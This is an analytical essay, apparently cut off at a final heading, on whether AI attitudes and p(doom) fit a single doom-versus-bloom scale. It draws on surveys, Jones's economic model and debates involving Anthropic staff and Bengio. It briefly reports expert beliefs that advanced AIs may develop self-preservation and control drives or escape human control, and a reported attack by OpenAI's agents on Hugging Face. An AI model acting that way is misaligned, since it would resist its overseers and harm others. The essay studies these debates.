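Psychologists have built general scales that measure attitudes to AI on one dimension or on two. *Attitudes towards AI* introduces the ATTARI-12, a set of 12 statements meant to measure a single dimension from aversion to enthusiasm. The statements cover thoughts, feelings and intentions, but not specific uses of AI. The General Attitudes towards AI Scale instead gives each person a positive and a negative score. According to *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI*, the positive score reflects beliefs that AI can create economic opportunities and improve work, while the negative score reflects concerns about ethics, misuse and loss of control.

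The results from both scales could be right, because the scales measure different things. The ATTARI-12 includes "AI has more disadvantages than advantages" and "When I think about AI, I have mostly positive feelings". Because of the words "more" and "mostly", people have to weigh the good against the bad before they answer. Gus, who has strong hopes and strong fears, would have to combine them into one overall judgment. On the two-factor scale, he could agree both that AI will improve work and that people will misuse it. So overall verdicts on AI may have one dimension while beliefs about its effects have two.

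Even on the ATTARI-12, people can be unafraid of AI without being enthusiastic about it. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, a survey of doctors with experience of intensive care, 71% disagreed with "I am afraid of AI". But when asked whether they had mostly positive feelings about AI, the doctors averaged 3.05 out of 5, barely above the midpoint.

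Polls also find that many people are both excited and nervous about AI. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, almost equal numbers said that AI makes them excited and that it makes them nervous, and many said both. The two feelings look more like opposites when regions are compared, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. A chart of regional averages could therefore suggest a single scale from nervous to excited, which would describe individuals poorly.

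### AI researchers' forecasts

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). This question comes closer to asking for a full distribution of outcomes than a request for a p(doom) does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls respondents net optimists if they found good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

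| Group | Answer | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Net optimists | 68% |
| Net optimists | At least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes | 48% |
| Net pessimists | At least a 5% chance of extremely good outcomes | 59% |
| All respondents | At least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes | 58% |
| All respondents | Some chance of both extremes | 64% |

About 33% of all respondents (68% × 48%) were net optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. They make up more than half of the 58% of respondents who gave such outcomes at least that chance. A doom-versus-bloom scale that showed people's overall judgement would therefore put most of that 58% on the bloom side, even though these researchers saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

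These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since, so they are a poor guide to what researchers expect today. They are still good evidence that optimists can see a serious risk of disaster and pessimists a fair chance of a very good outcome.

### Tool or agent?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed a much smaller group of experts but asked more about their reasons. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, and 111 people took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

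Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" cluster believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster believe that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

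Two clusters of beliefs may still lie on one dimension. "I love coffee" and "I can't stand coffee" would fall into different clusters but belong at opposite ends of one line. Field drew a network that linked any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25 and did not report a factor analysis, so the number of dimensions is uncertain. If people who accept the tool statements mostly reject the agent statements, a single line from tool to agent would describe their views well.

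It can't describe all of them, however. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the headlines exaggerate the risks but still want specialists working on them.

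The statement that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients (beings whose welfare we should care about) barely correlated with the others. 57% agreed with it and 21% disagreed. The weak correlation suggests that concern for AIs themselves is a separate dimension, which would matter for telling Dee, who would be proud of AI successors, from Wes, who would be horrified by them.

Experts who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation) also tended to be less inclined to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23,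 which means familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's participants read a short text during the survey and their views barely changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who said they knew more about AI were no more or less worried than others.

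Field's sample may also have strengthened the correlations. About 9% of the participants were AI safety researchers, and they disagreed far more than the others did that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. Even if these two beliefs were unrelated within each group, the gap between the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.15 in the whole sample. If Field had invited more safety researchers, the tool and agent views would have looked even more like positions on a single dimension.

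### Effectiveness, trajectory and reasons

In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) proposes describing public talk about AI with three dimensions: valence (whether someone thinks AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how capable and reliable they think it is), and trajectory (how fast they expect it to improve, spread and affect the world). In this account, as in Gebru and Torres's, AI "hype" and AI "doom" differ only in valence.

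Morris combines effectiveness and trajectory into one axis of her two-axis chart because she thinks they usually go together. She keeps them separate in the framework because the view that AI is normal technology is an exception. This makes sense for someone like Narayanan, who rates AI's potential highly but expects slow change. A combined axis would have to put him somewhere in between.

The VET framework is based on examples from the media, not on survey data, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly the three dimensions correlate among people. It does suggest that surveys should ask about each dimension separately. The 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey were almost entirely about valence, and Field's statements often mixed valence with power.

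Researchers can also look for dimensions in the reasons people give. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show that features many AI researchers. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements about AI's risks and effects into chains of reasons, and a third combined their results. The models labelled each reason as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.

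Koçak and her co-authors then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairs. They looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. If disagreements arose at random, each kind of reason would make up the same share of root disagreements as of all reasons.

| Kind of reason | Share of all reasons | Share of root disagreements |
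|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a serious failure. The causes and forecasts in the table suggest that a scale of overall judgement would reflect what these guests expect to happen much more than what they want.

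Values seemed to play a larger part in the debate about AI companions, though that debate was too small for Koçak and colleagues to be sure. Only about a quarter of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments about companionship contradicted each other, compared with 82% of those about existential risk. For example, a person can believe that chatbots make lonely people feel better and also that friendship with a human is worth more. The two ends of a doom-versus-bloom scale are therefore much closer to being opposites for existential risk than for companionship.

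Even there, optimists had different reasons. Ten arguments were based on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon, and six on the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. News of a breakthrough would undermine the first kind of argument but not necessarily the second. Some guests also made both optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, perhaps sometimes in different years.

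These results apply to one podcast, and they depend on what the models inferred about reasons guests left unstated. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one such reason. Guests left values unstated more often than any other kind of reason, so the small role of values is one of the less certain findings. But it is consistent with the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned researchers, who also disagreed mainly about what AI would do.

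### How questions and samples change the answer

Americans look much less hopeful about AI in Pew Research Center's question about daily life than in some other polls. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited (up from 37% in 2021), 37% were equally concerned and excited (down from 45%), and 9% were more excited (down from 18%). But when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, 42% chose good and 57% chose bad, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

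The share with a negative view is similar in both polls, but the share with a positive view is more than four times as high in the second. The most likely reason is Pew's middle answer, since many people choose one when a survey offers it (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). But the two questions measure slightly different things. A person might, for example, find AI unsettling in daily life and still think it good for society. The gap therefore doesn't show that most of Pew's middle group would lean toward "good" when pressed. Roser compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them, so the direction is more reliable than any one percentage.

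Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked more specific questions and reached a more optimistic conclusion. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, they surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, after half of them had spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and that Guingrich and Graziano concluded that the public was generally positive about AI. Yet that same year Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

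These results are compatible, because people can worry about AI in their daily lives without expecting it to conquer the world. The sample may also have affected the results. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users may be more comfortable with technology than most people. In this study, people who were more comfortable with technology had more favourable views. People who were lonelier or more neurotic had less favourable views, which somewhat supports Heninger's idea that a general mood affects the answers.

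Different samples probably also explain part of the gap between the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed and the AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey of researchers was biased toward alarm. AI Impacts has a good answer to the charge that worried people drove the result. It says that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5% as everyone else.

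The effect of question wording is harder to dismiss. The same researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but in every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is difficult to explain except by how people read the two questions. Where a person falls on a scale of how powerful they expect AI to be could therefore depend heavily on which question they were asked.

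Which group looks more hopeful can also depend on the topic. Pew Research Center found that 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the public. On elections, 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected harm, while 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected benefits. Experts were far more hopeful than the public about medicine but, on balance, slightly gloomier about elections.

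Group averages alone can't show whether medicine and elections need separate lines, because that depends on whether the people who are most hopeful about medicine are also the most hopeful about elections. Similarly, nearly everyone finds addition easier than calculus, but the same pupils may be best at both.

Even beliefs about doom can have several dimensions. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues created a measure of people's beliefs about the end of the world from any cause. They found five dimensions: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine power will cause it, how much control a person has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Two people with the same p(doom) could differ on all five.

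### Is one line close enough?

Even with a correlation of 0.48, two measures will often disagree about which of two people is closer to doom. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that both measures put two randomly chosen people in the same order is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between the measures.

| Correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
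| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

At the Clearer Thinking survey's average correlation of 0.48, whichever of two people worries more about deepfakes would also worry more about superintelligence about two times in three, compared with half the time if the two worries were unrelated.

Single answers are noisy, so the underlying worries may be more closely related than the answers, which correlate at 0.48. If people rated each concern again a week later and their two answers correlated at only 0.7, the correlation between the true levels of two worries would be 0.48 divided by 0.7, or about 0.69. In a random pair of people, the one more worried about the first concern would then also be more worried about the second nearly three times in four.

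For the AI researchers, we can roughly compare overall judgement with p(doom). Among net optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and the published figures imply that about 79% of everyone else did. As yes-or-no answers, the two measures correlate at about 0.3. Reducing a forecast to yes or no loses information, so the correlation between the full answers is probably higher, perhaps 0.5. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a high chance of an extremely bad outcome makes it harder to be a net optimist.

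At a correlation of 0.5, p(doom) and overall judgement would put one pair of people in three in opposite orders. A chart of forty such researchers contains 780 pairs, so about 260 would change order depending on which measure it showed. The line would still separate most people near one end from most people near the other, but the order of neighbours would be unreliable.

The correlations could also change. In the Clearer Thinking survey, conservatives and progressives were about equally worried overall. Eleven months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The surveys asked different questions, so how much opinion moved is uncertain. But if the parties take opposite sides on AI, their supporters may start to adopt whole sets of answers, and a single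 scale would then describe Americans' views better than it does now.

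## Does a place on the scale predict what someone wants done?

To decide whether to build advanced AI, people need to know both the probability of catastrophe and what they would gain by taking the risk. Even so, people often expect a position on a doom-versus-bloom scale to show what someone wants done about AI. Shapira, for example, thought that Tegmark's and Ball's policies followed from their p(doom)s.

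### When is a risk worth taking?

Suppose the only choice is between building advanced AI now and never building it. Compared with a world without it, success brings a gain of *G* and catastrophe brings a loss of *L*. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, building AI is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* on average, which is above zero when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equally large, the cutoff is 50%. It falls to 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain.

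Jo puts the chance of extinction at 15%. She would give up today's world only for at least a 90% chance of abundance, so the highest risk of extinction she would accept is 10%, and she wouldn't build advanced AI. Kit puts the chance of extinction at 20% but would accept even odds of abundance or extinction, so Kit would build it. A p(doom) scale places Kit closer to doom than Jo, even though Jo is the one who wants to stop.

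Not building AI may also be dangerous. For example, humanity might die in a pandemic that AI would have helped prevent. If *q* is the chance of an equally bad catastrophe without AI, the cutoff rises to (*G* + *q* × *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

| Size of the loss | Cutoff if not building is safe | Cutoff if not building carries a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 60% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 28% |
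| 99 times the gain | 1% | 21% |

In the bottom row, the cutoff is close to 20%, the risk of catastrophe without building, because someone who cares far more about avoiding catastrophe than about the benefits of AI will want whichever option is less likely to end in one.

A company that is sure its rivals will build superintelligence anyway will expect the world to face the dangers, and perhaps get the benefits, whether or not it takes part. Its main question is then whether its own work makes a catastrophe more or less likely. An executive with a p(doom) of 60% could reasonably carry on if it would be 61% without the company, while one with a p(doom) of 2% should consider stopping if it would be 1% without the company.

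### Jones's model of growth and extinction

A gain that is mostly money is hard to compare with the loss of everyone's life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from a typical American estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes.

In his first model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, the point at which the 1% risk cancels out the 10% gain. Today a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so at some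 point they should stop.

When they should stop depends on how fast the value of extra income falls, which Jones represents with a number called γ (gamma). If someone's income doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
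| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should stop immediately in all three cases, because the limit falls to five years of consumption and a year of life is already worth six. So two people with γ at 1 could disagree by one percentage point about the yearly risk, and one would use the AI for 40 years while the other wouldn't use it at all. (Jones says that he made up both risk figures to show how the model works.)

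His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for four versions of success.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
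| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, the simple rule also gives 7.1% as the largest risk worth taking for infinite wealth. If death scores 0 and a year of life today scores 6, a year of infinite wealth scores only 7, because extra money soon adds almost nothing. Ordinary growth would raise the average score to 6.5 anyway, once Jones has discounted later years. With AI, people could therefore gain 0.5 or lose 6.5, and the gamble breaks even when the risk of death is 0.5 / 7, or 7.1%.

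Longer lives raise the cutoff much more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Two people with a γ of 2 and a p(doom) of 10% could therefore disagree about building AI because one expects it only to make people rich and the other also expects it to double their lifespans. In Jones's model, poor people should also accept more risk than rich people, since they have more to gain from extra consumption.

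Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, so their cutoffs would be lower than his.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of doom and, if the risk couldn't be eliminated, might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. This changes only if there is no limit to how much extra consumption can improve life.

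The LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* connects Jones's cutoff to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", after the scholar who bargained with the devil. Interviewers who ask for a p(doom) rarely ask for a Faust parameter too, but without it they can't tell whether someone with a p(doom) of 10% would favor building AI or stopping.

### Why people who fear AI build it

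Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and his company is still building more capable models. If not building AI were safe, he would have to think the loss was at most three times as large as the gain for building it to be worth the risk. He expects a very large gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He also thinks that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian governments.

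But his main objection to the rule would probably be that it treats *p* as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic can encourage other companies to make those choices. He calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

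Amodei's view of slowing down has also changed, for reasons that p(doom) doesn't measure. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he wanted one, because AI had begun to speed up its own development, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and researchers could now learn a lot from an extra year or two. Someone whose p(doom) was the same in both years could have opposed a slowdown in 2023 and supported one in 2026.

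Some critics have a simpler explanation, that AI executives don't believe their own warnings. Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried. This is good evidence that the fear is real. But executives who sincerely fear AI may still find the arguments for building it more convincing because they have companies to run. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace.

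### Staying, leaving and urging others to leave

Anthropic staff with similar fears responded in different ways. Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger, whose own estimate was above 10%, still stayed to lead the company's alignment research.

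Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he agrees with Coxon that the companies are imposing an unprecedented risk on society. But he stayed in the field and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe the companies' systems are.

Stanciuc thinks that Coxon and Hubinger disagree about whether it is a good enough argument that less careful companies will take the lead if a careful one stops. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). If that belief is correct, staying at Anthropic might reduce the risk. If Anthropic mainly speeds up its rivals, even a safety researcher there might be helping to increase the risk. Two people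 with the same p(doom) could still disagree about that argument.

Yoshua Bengio rejects the argument about rivals. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asks safety-minded staff to quit because he thinks that no company or country is ready to build advanced AI safely and that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough. He also writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, that is a cutoff of zero, which would make it hard to justify even the attempt by his own nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that stays under human control. He presumably means that companies have no right to impose such a risk on everyone else.

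These examples are better evidence about careers than about policy. Amodei and another Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. When Bengio, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council, Bengio found their speeches very similar to his own. People who fear AI may therefore agree about government policy more often than their choice of employer suggests.

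### The coalition against Anthropic

In November 2026, people from almost every part of the AI debate signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised and published the statement shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that benefits itself, and racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control.

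The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement under the name Beff Jezos to build AI as fast as possible. Gary Marcus also signed, as did Émile Torres, who considers Soares's and Verdon's movements closely related. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

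The psychologist Steven Pinker signed too. Five days after the statement came out, he published a long essay against AI doom, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in which he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and mocks a scenario where a superintelligence cures most diseases and then kills everyone with biological weapons. Signing the statement is consistent with writing the essay, because someone can think that a company is hiding safety problems in its products without expecting those products to wipe out humanity.

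Tegmark and Marcus, the two names directly before Amodei's on Doom or Bloom, both signed. Their closeness to him on the scale makes it hard to explain the signatures as another case of people at opposite ends giving the same answer for opposite reasons. That explanation might fit Soares, who could object that Anthropic is too reckless, and Verdon, who could object that it wants rules that would hold back its competitors.

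The statement asks people to reject one company's attempt to gain power. It doesn't ask governments to ban, slow or speed up anything, so it doesn't show that the signatories want the same policy. If the Center for AI Safety had added a sentence calling for a ban on superintelligence, Soares could have signed it happily, and Verdon would almost certainly have refused. A scale might predict quite well which signatories would support such a ban, even though it fails to predict who distrusts Anthropic.

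### The same worries, opposite remedies

The programmer Armin Ronacher agreed with all of the observations in Amodei's September essay and largely shared its concerns, but he strongly opposed its conclusion. Amodei wants companies and governments to control how fast AI advances, and he wants the United States to keep its lead over China. Ronacher thinks this would let a few American companies decide who can use a technology that they built from everybody else's public work.

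Ronacher would prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argues that requiring companies to release their models this way would stop them from distorting the market by selling access at a loss, and that AI would then develop at a safer pace without anyone having to set that pace. He is grateful to Chinese developers for copying the abilities of American models and releasing the results.

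This is an imperfect example of two people with the same p(doom), since Ronacher doesn't expect AI to cause extinction even if nobody slows down. He worries mainly about what AI will do to people who don't control it. That difference may explain much of the disagreement. Open release appeals to someone who fears that two companies will have too much power, but it terrifies someone who fears that one copy of a model could help start a pandemic, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

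Karpf has a third view. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He and Amodei would give similar answers to a question about whether AI should slow down, but different answers to one about who should decide.

### Optimism as a forecast and as a resolve

The word "optimist" can also mislead people about which policies someone supports. An optimist who forecasts that AI will go well may see little reason to interfere, while one who has resolved to make it go well may want strict laws and much more safety research.

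Bengio writes that he is more confident than ever that AI is on course to stay under human control, but in the same essay he asks people to leave their jobs because the world is in danger. A few lines before expressing that confidence, he says that he didn't expect enough regulation in time. His confidence is in LawZero's research, which he thinks needs more time and more people.

Amodei's optimism also combines a forecast with a resolve, since he expects the risk to be small if people make the right choices and he intends to make them. Bengio is unconvinced, because he thinks the heads of the big AI companies often talk about the risk but don't act as if they believe they have a choice. It is fair to test a resolve by looking at actions, which we can check before we know whether the forecast was right. For example, we can see whether a company gives outside evaluators access to its systems,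 or delays a model when tests go badly.

Resolve can sometimes make a forecast come true. The philosopher William James described a mountaineer who has to leap to safety and is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. Confidence may likewise help a researcher keep working on a hard problem. But superintelligence won't become safer just because its developers are confident, and an overconfident developer may skip tests that a nervous one would run. Adding resolve to a forecast therefore makes it less useful to anyone deciding how cautious to be.

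### Choosing beliefs that suit you

A person may also arrive at both a p(doom) and a policy by asking what sort of person holds them. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) admits that he is strongly motivated by "the type of guy I'd be" if he believed something. He is upbeat, likes markets and thinks technology has made life enormously better. He would like to be at the opposite end from the Unabomber on any axis, so he feels drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering anyone's survival.

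Masley compares this to filling a plate at a buffet with some effective altruism and some techno-optimism. He doesn't think it is an adult way to reason about the next ten years, because the same taste would have led him to play down both world wars before they started.

He has resisted it before by looking at the evidence instead of asking whether an upbeat person would be worried. Shortly before COVID closed the school where he taught, he told his students to take their things home every day, while most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea of a closure. He didn't enjoy predicting disaster, but he could see that the disease was spreading fast. He had also gone to work on the day of an anonymous shooting threat, because he knew that such threats were nearly always false.

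Masley suspects that many other people feel the same pull, though his only evidence is his own experience. If he is right, p(doom) and policy views could be closely correlated without either causing the other. Someone who likes markets might oppose regulation and give a low p(doom) because both positions fit that preference. Evidence of danger might then raise their p(doom) without changing their politics.

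What people do can also shape what they believe. Bengio writes that for years he played down the risks because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. If he had answered a survey of AI researchers at that time, he would have given a low risk while continuing to build AI, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that he kept building it because he thought the risk was low.

### Do worried people want stricter rules?

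Despite these exceptions, people who see more danger in AI do tend to want more restrictions on it. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who perceived more risk were more likely to support slowing AI development, and also more likely to support bans on some kinds of advanced AI (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*).

Another survey analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), estimates that 59.8% of people who think current rules are not strict enough strongly fear that AI will become uncontrollable. Among people who think the rules are appropriate, the figure is 28.7%. If the two groups were the same size, about 68% of people with the strong fear would want stricter rules, compared with 36% of everyone else. The difference is substantial, but about a third of the people with the strong fear would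 still think the current rules are appropriate.

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found a similar pattern when they compared 400 American voters with 120 AI experts. The voters thought AI's dangers were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow or pause development. This is weaker evidence, since voters and experts differ in many other ways, including whether they earn a living from AI. Despite these differences, more than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks.

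Mild policies appeal to people all along the scale. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while 72% wanted more priority for safety research. If "just over half" means about 52%, at least a fifth of the researchers gave a chance below 10% and still wanted safety research to have more priority. Similarly, 96% of the people Kestin and Soares surveyed after Soares's talk at Harvard agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and with agreement that broad, p(doom) can't help much in predicting who agrees.

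Questions about building or stopping superintelligence should separate people better. Suppose equal numbers of people have cutoffs of 2%, 10% and 35%, roughly the range Jones found for rapid growth without longer lives. The simple rule then predicts how many would build at each p(doom).

| p(doom) | Share who would build |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% |

In this population, p(doom) is strongly related to the policy people want, but using it to guess what a particular person at 5% or 20% wants would be wrong one time in three. The real debate looks somewhat similar. Yudkowsky and Tegmark, with figures above 90%, want to stop superintelligence, and Andreessen, at zero, doesn't. Amodei, Musk, Hinton, Bengio and Hubinger have all given figures between about 10% and 25%, yet two of them run AI companies and another is asking those companies' staff to resign.

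Surveys could better predict what someone wants done by asking about trust as well as risk. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This could help explain why a person can share nearly all of Amodei's worries and reject his remedy. They may want to know who would be in charge of slowing AI down before deciding whether to support it.

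## Do several axes or questions place people better?

People who dislike the doom-versus-bloom scale have built many alternatives. Some add a second axis, some ask for a list of probabilities, and some are quizzes that assign each person a named character. Each extra question can separate people whom a single scale would place together, but it also adds work for the designer who chooses it and the respondents who answer it.

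### Two axes

One of the simplest alternatives is a pair of plus or minus signs, suggested by a LessWrong user who thought p(doom) mostly served to show who was a doomer. The first sign shows whether someone thinks dangerous AGI is far off (+) or close (−). The second shows whether they think alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is easy (+) or hard (−). Someone at "doom−−" thinks alignment is hard and there is little time to solve it.

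The signs show part of the reason for a person's worry. Two people could both have a p(doom) of 30%, one because she thinks the problem is hard and the other because he thinks time is short. He might be satisfied with a two-year pause, while she might think two years would hardly help.

But using signs means choosing one even for people near the middle. In 2023, for example, Bengio gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a decade, which is neither clearly close nor clearly far off.

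Daniel Faggella, who hopes that AI will one day deserve to succeed us, asks what people want instead of what they expect. He explained his matrix to Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. It has three columns for how far intelligence should go beyond humans:

- Preservation (1) rules out anything that comes close to surpassing humanity, including brain implants.
- Progression (2) allows enhanced brains and strong AI, mostly as tools for a future that stays human at its core.
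- Ascension (3) welcomes minds as far above ours as ours are above an amino acid.

The rows show how to get there: strict national and international control (A), collaboration through treaties and bodies such as the United Nations (B), or no regulation at all (C). Faggella puts himself in B3 and Bengio in B2. He puts Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is over 99.99%, near the border between A1 and A2.

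The matrix separates what people want now from where they hope to end up. Faggella thinks it may make sense to stay in B2 for a while, so he and Bengio might vote for the same treaty this year and still disagree about the long-term goal. The matrix also shows that people can fear AI without wanting humans to stay as they are. The 2025 interview with Yudkowsky on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, is titled "Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway", and the preservation column rules out augmentation.

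The podcast London Futurists recommends the matrix to anyone who thinks the only options are "accelerationists" and "doomers". However, the matrix doesn't record odds or dates, so people with p(doom)s of 1% and 90% could share a square. It also has no square for people who don't expect such AI. Most of the business people Faggella meets find the subject far-fetched and assume that their children will be enjoying the family lake house in twenty years. Bengio would have had no square eight or nine years earlier, when Faggella first interviewed him, because he didn't think the risk was worth considering.

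The two axes also aren't independent. Faggella notices that people who want preservation drift toward strict control, because it is hard to stop everyone from building advanced AI without strict control. Very few people are probably in the square for preservation without regulation. He calls the matrix a guide for conversation and doesn't want people to adopt a square for life. After someone picks a square, he asks which beliefs about the world led them there, because the square doesn't show that.

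### A dozen probabilities

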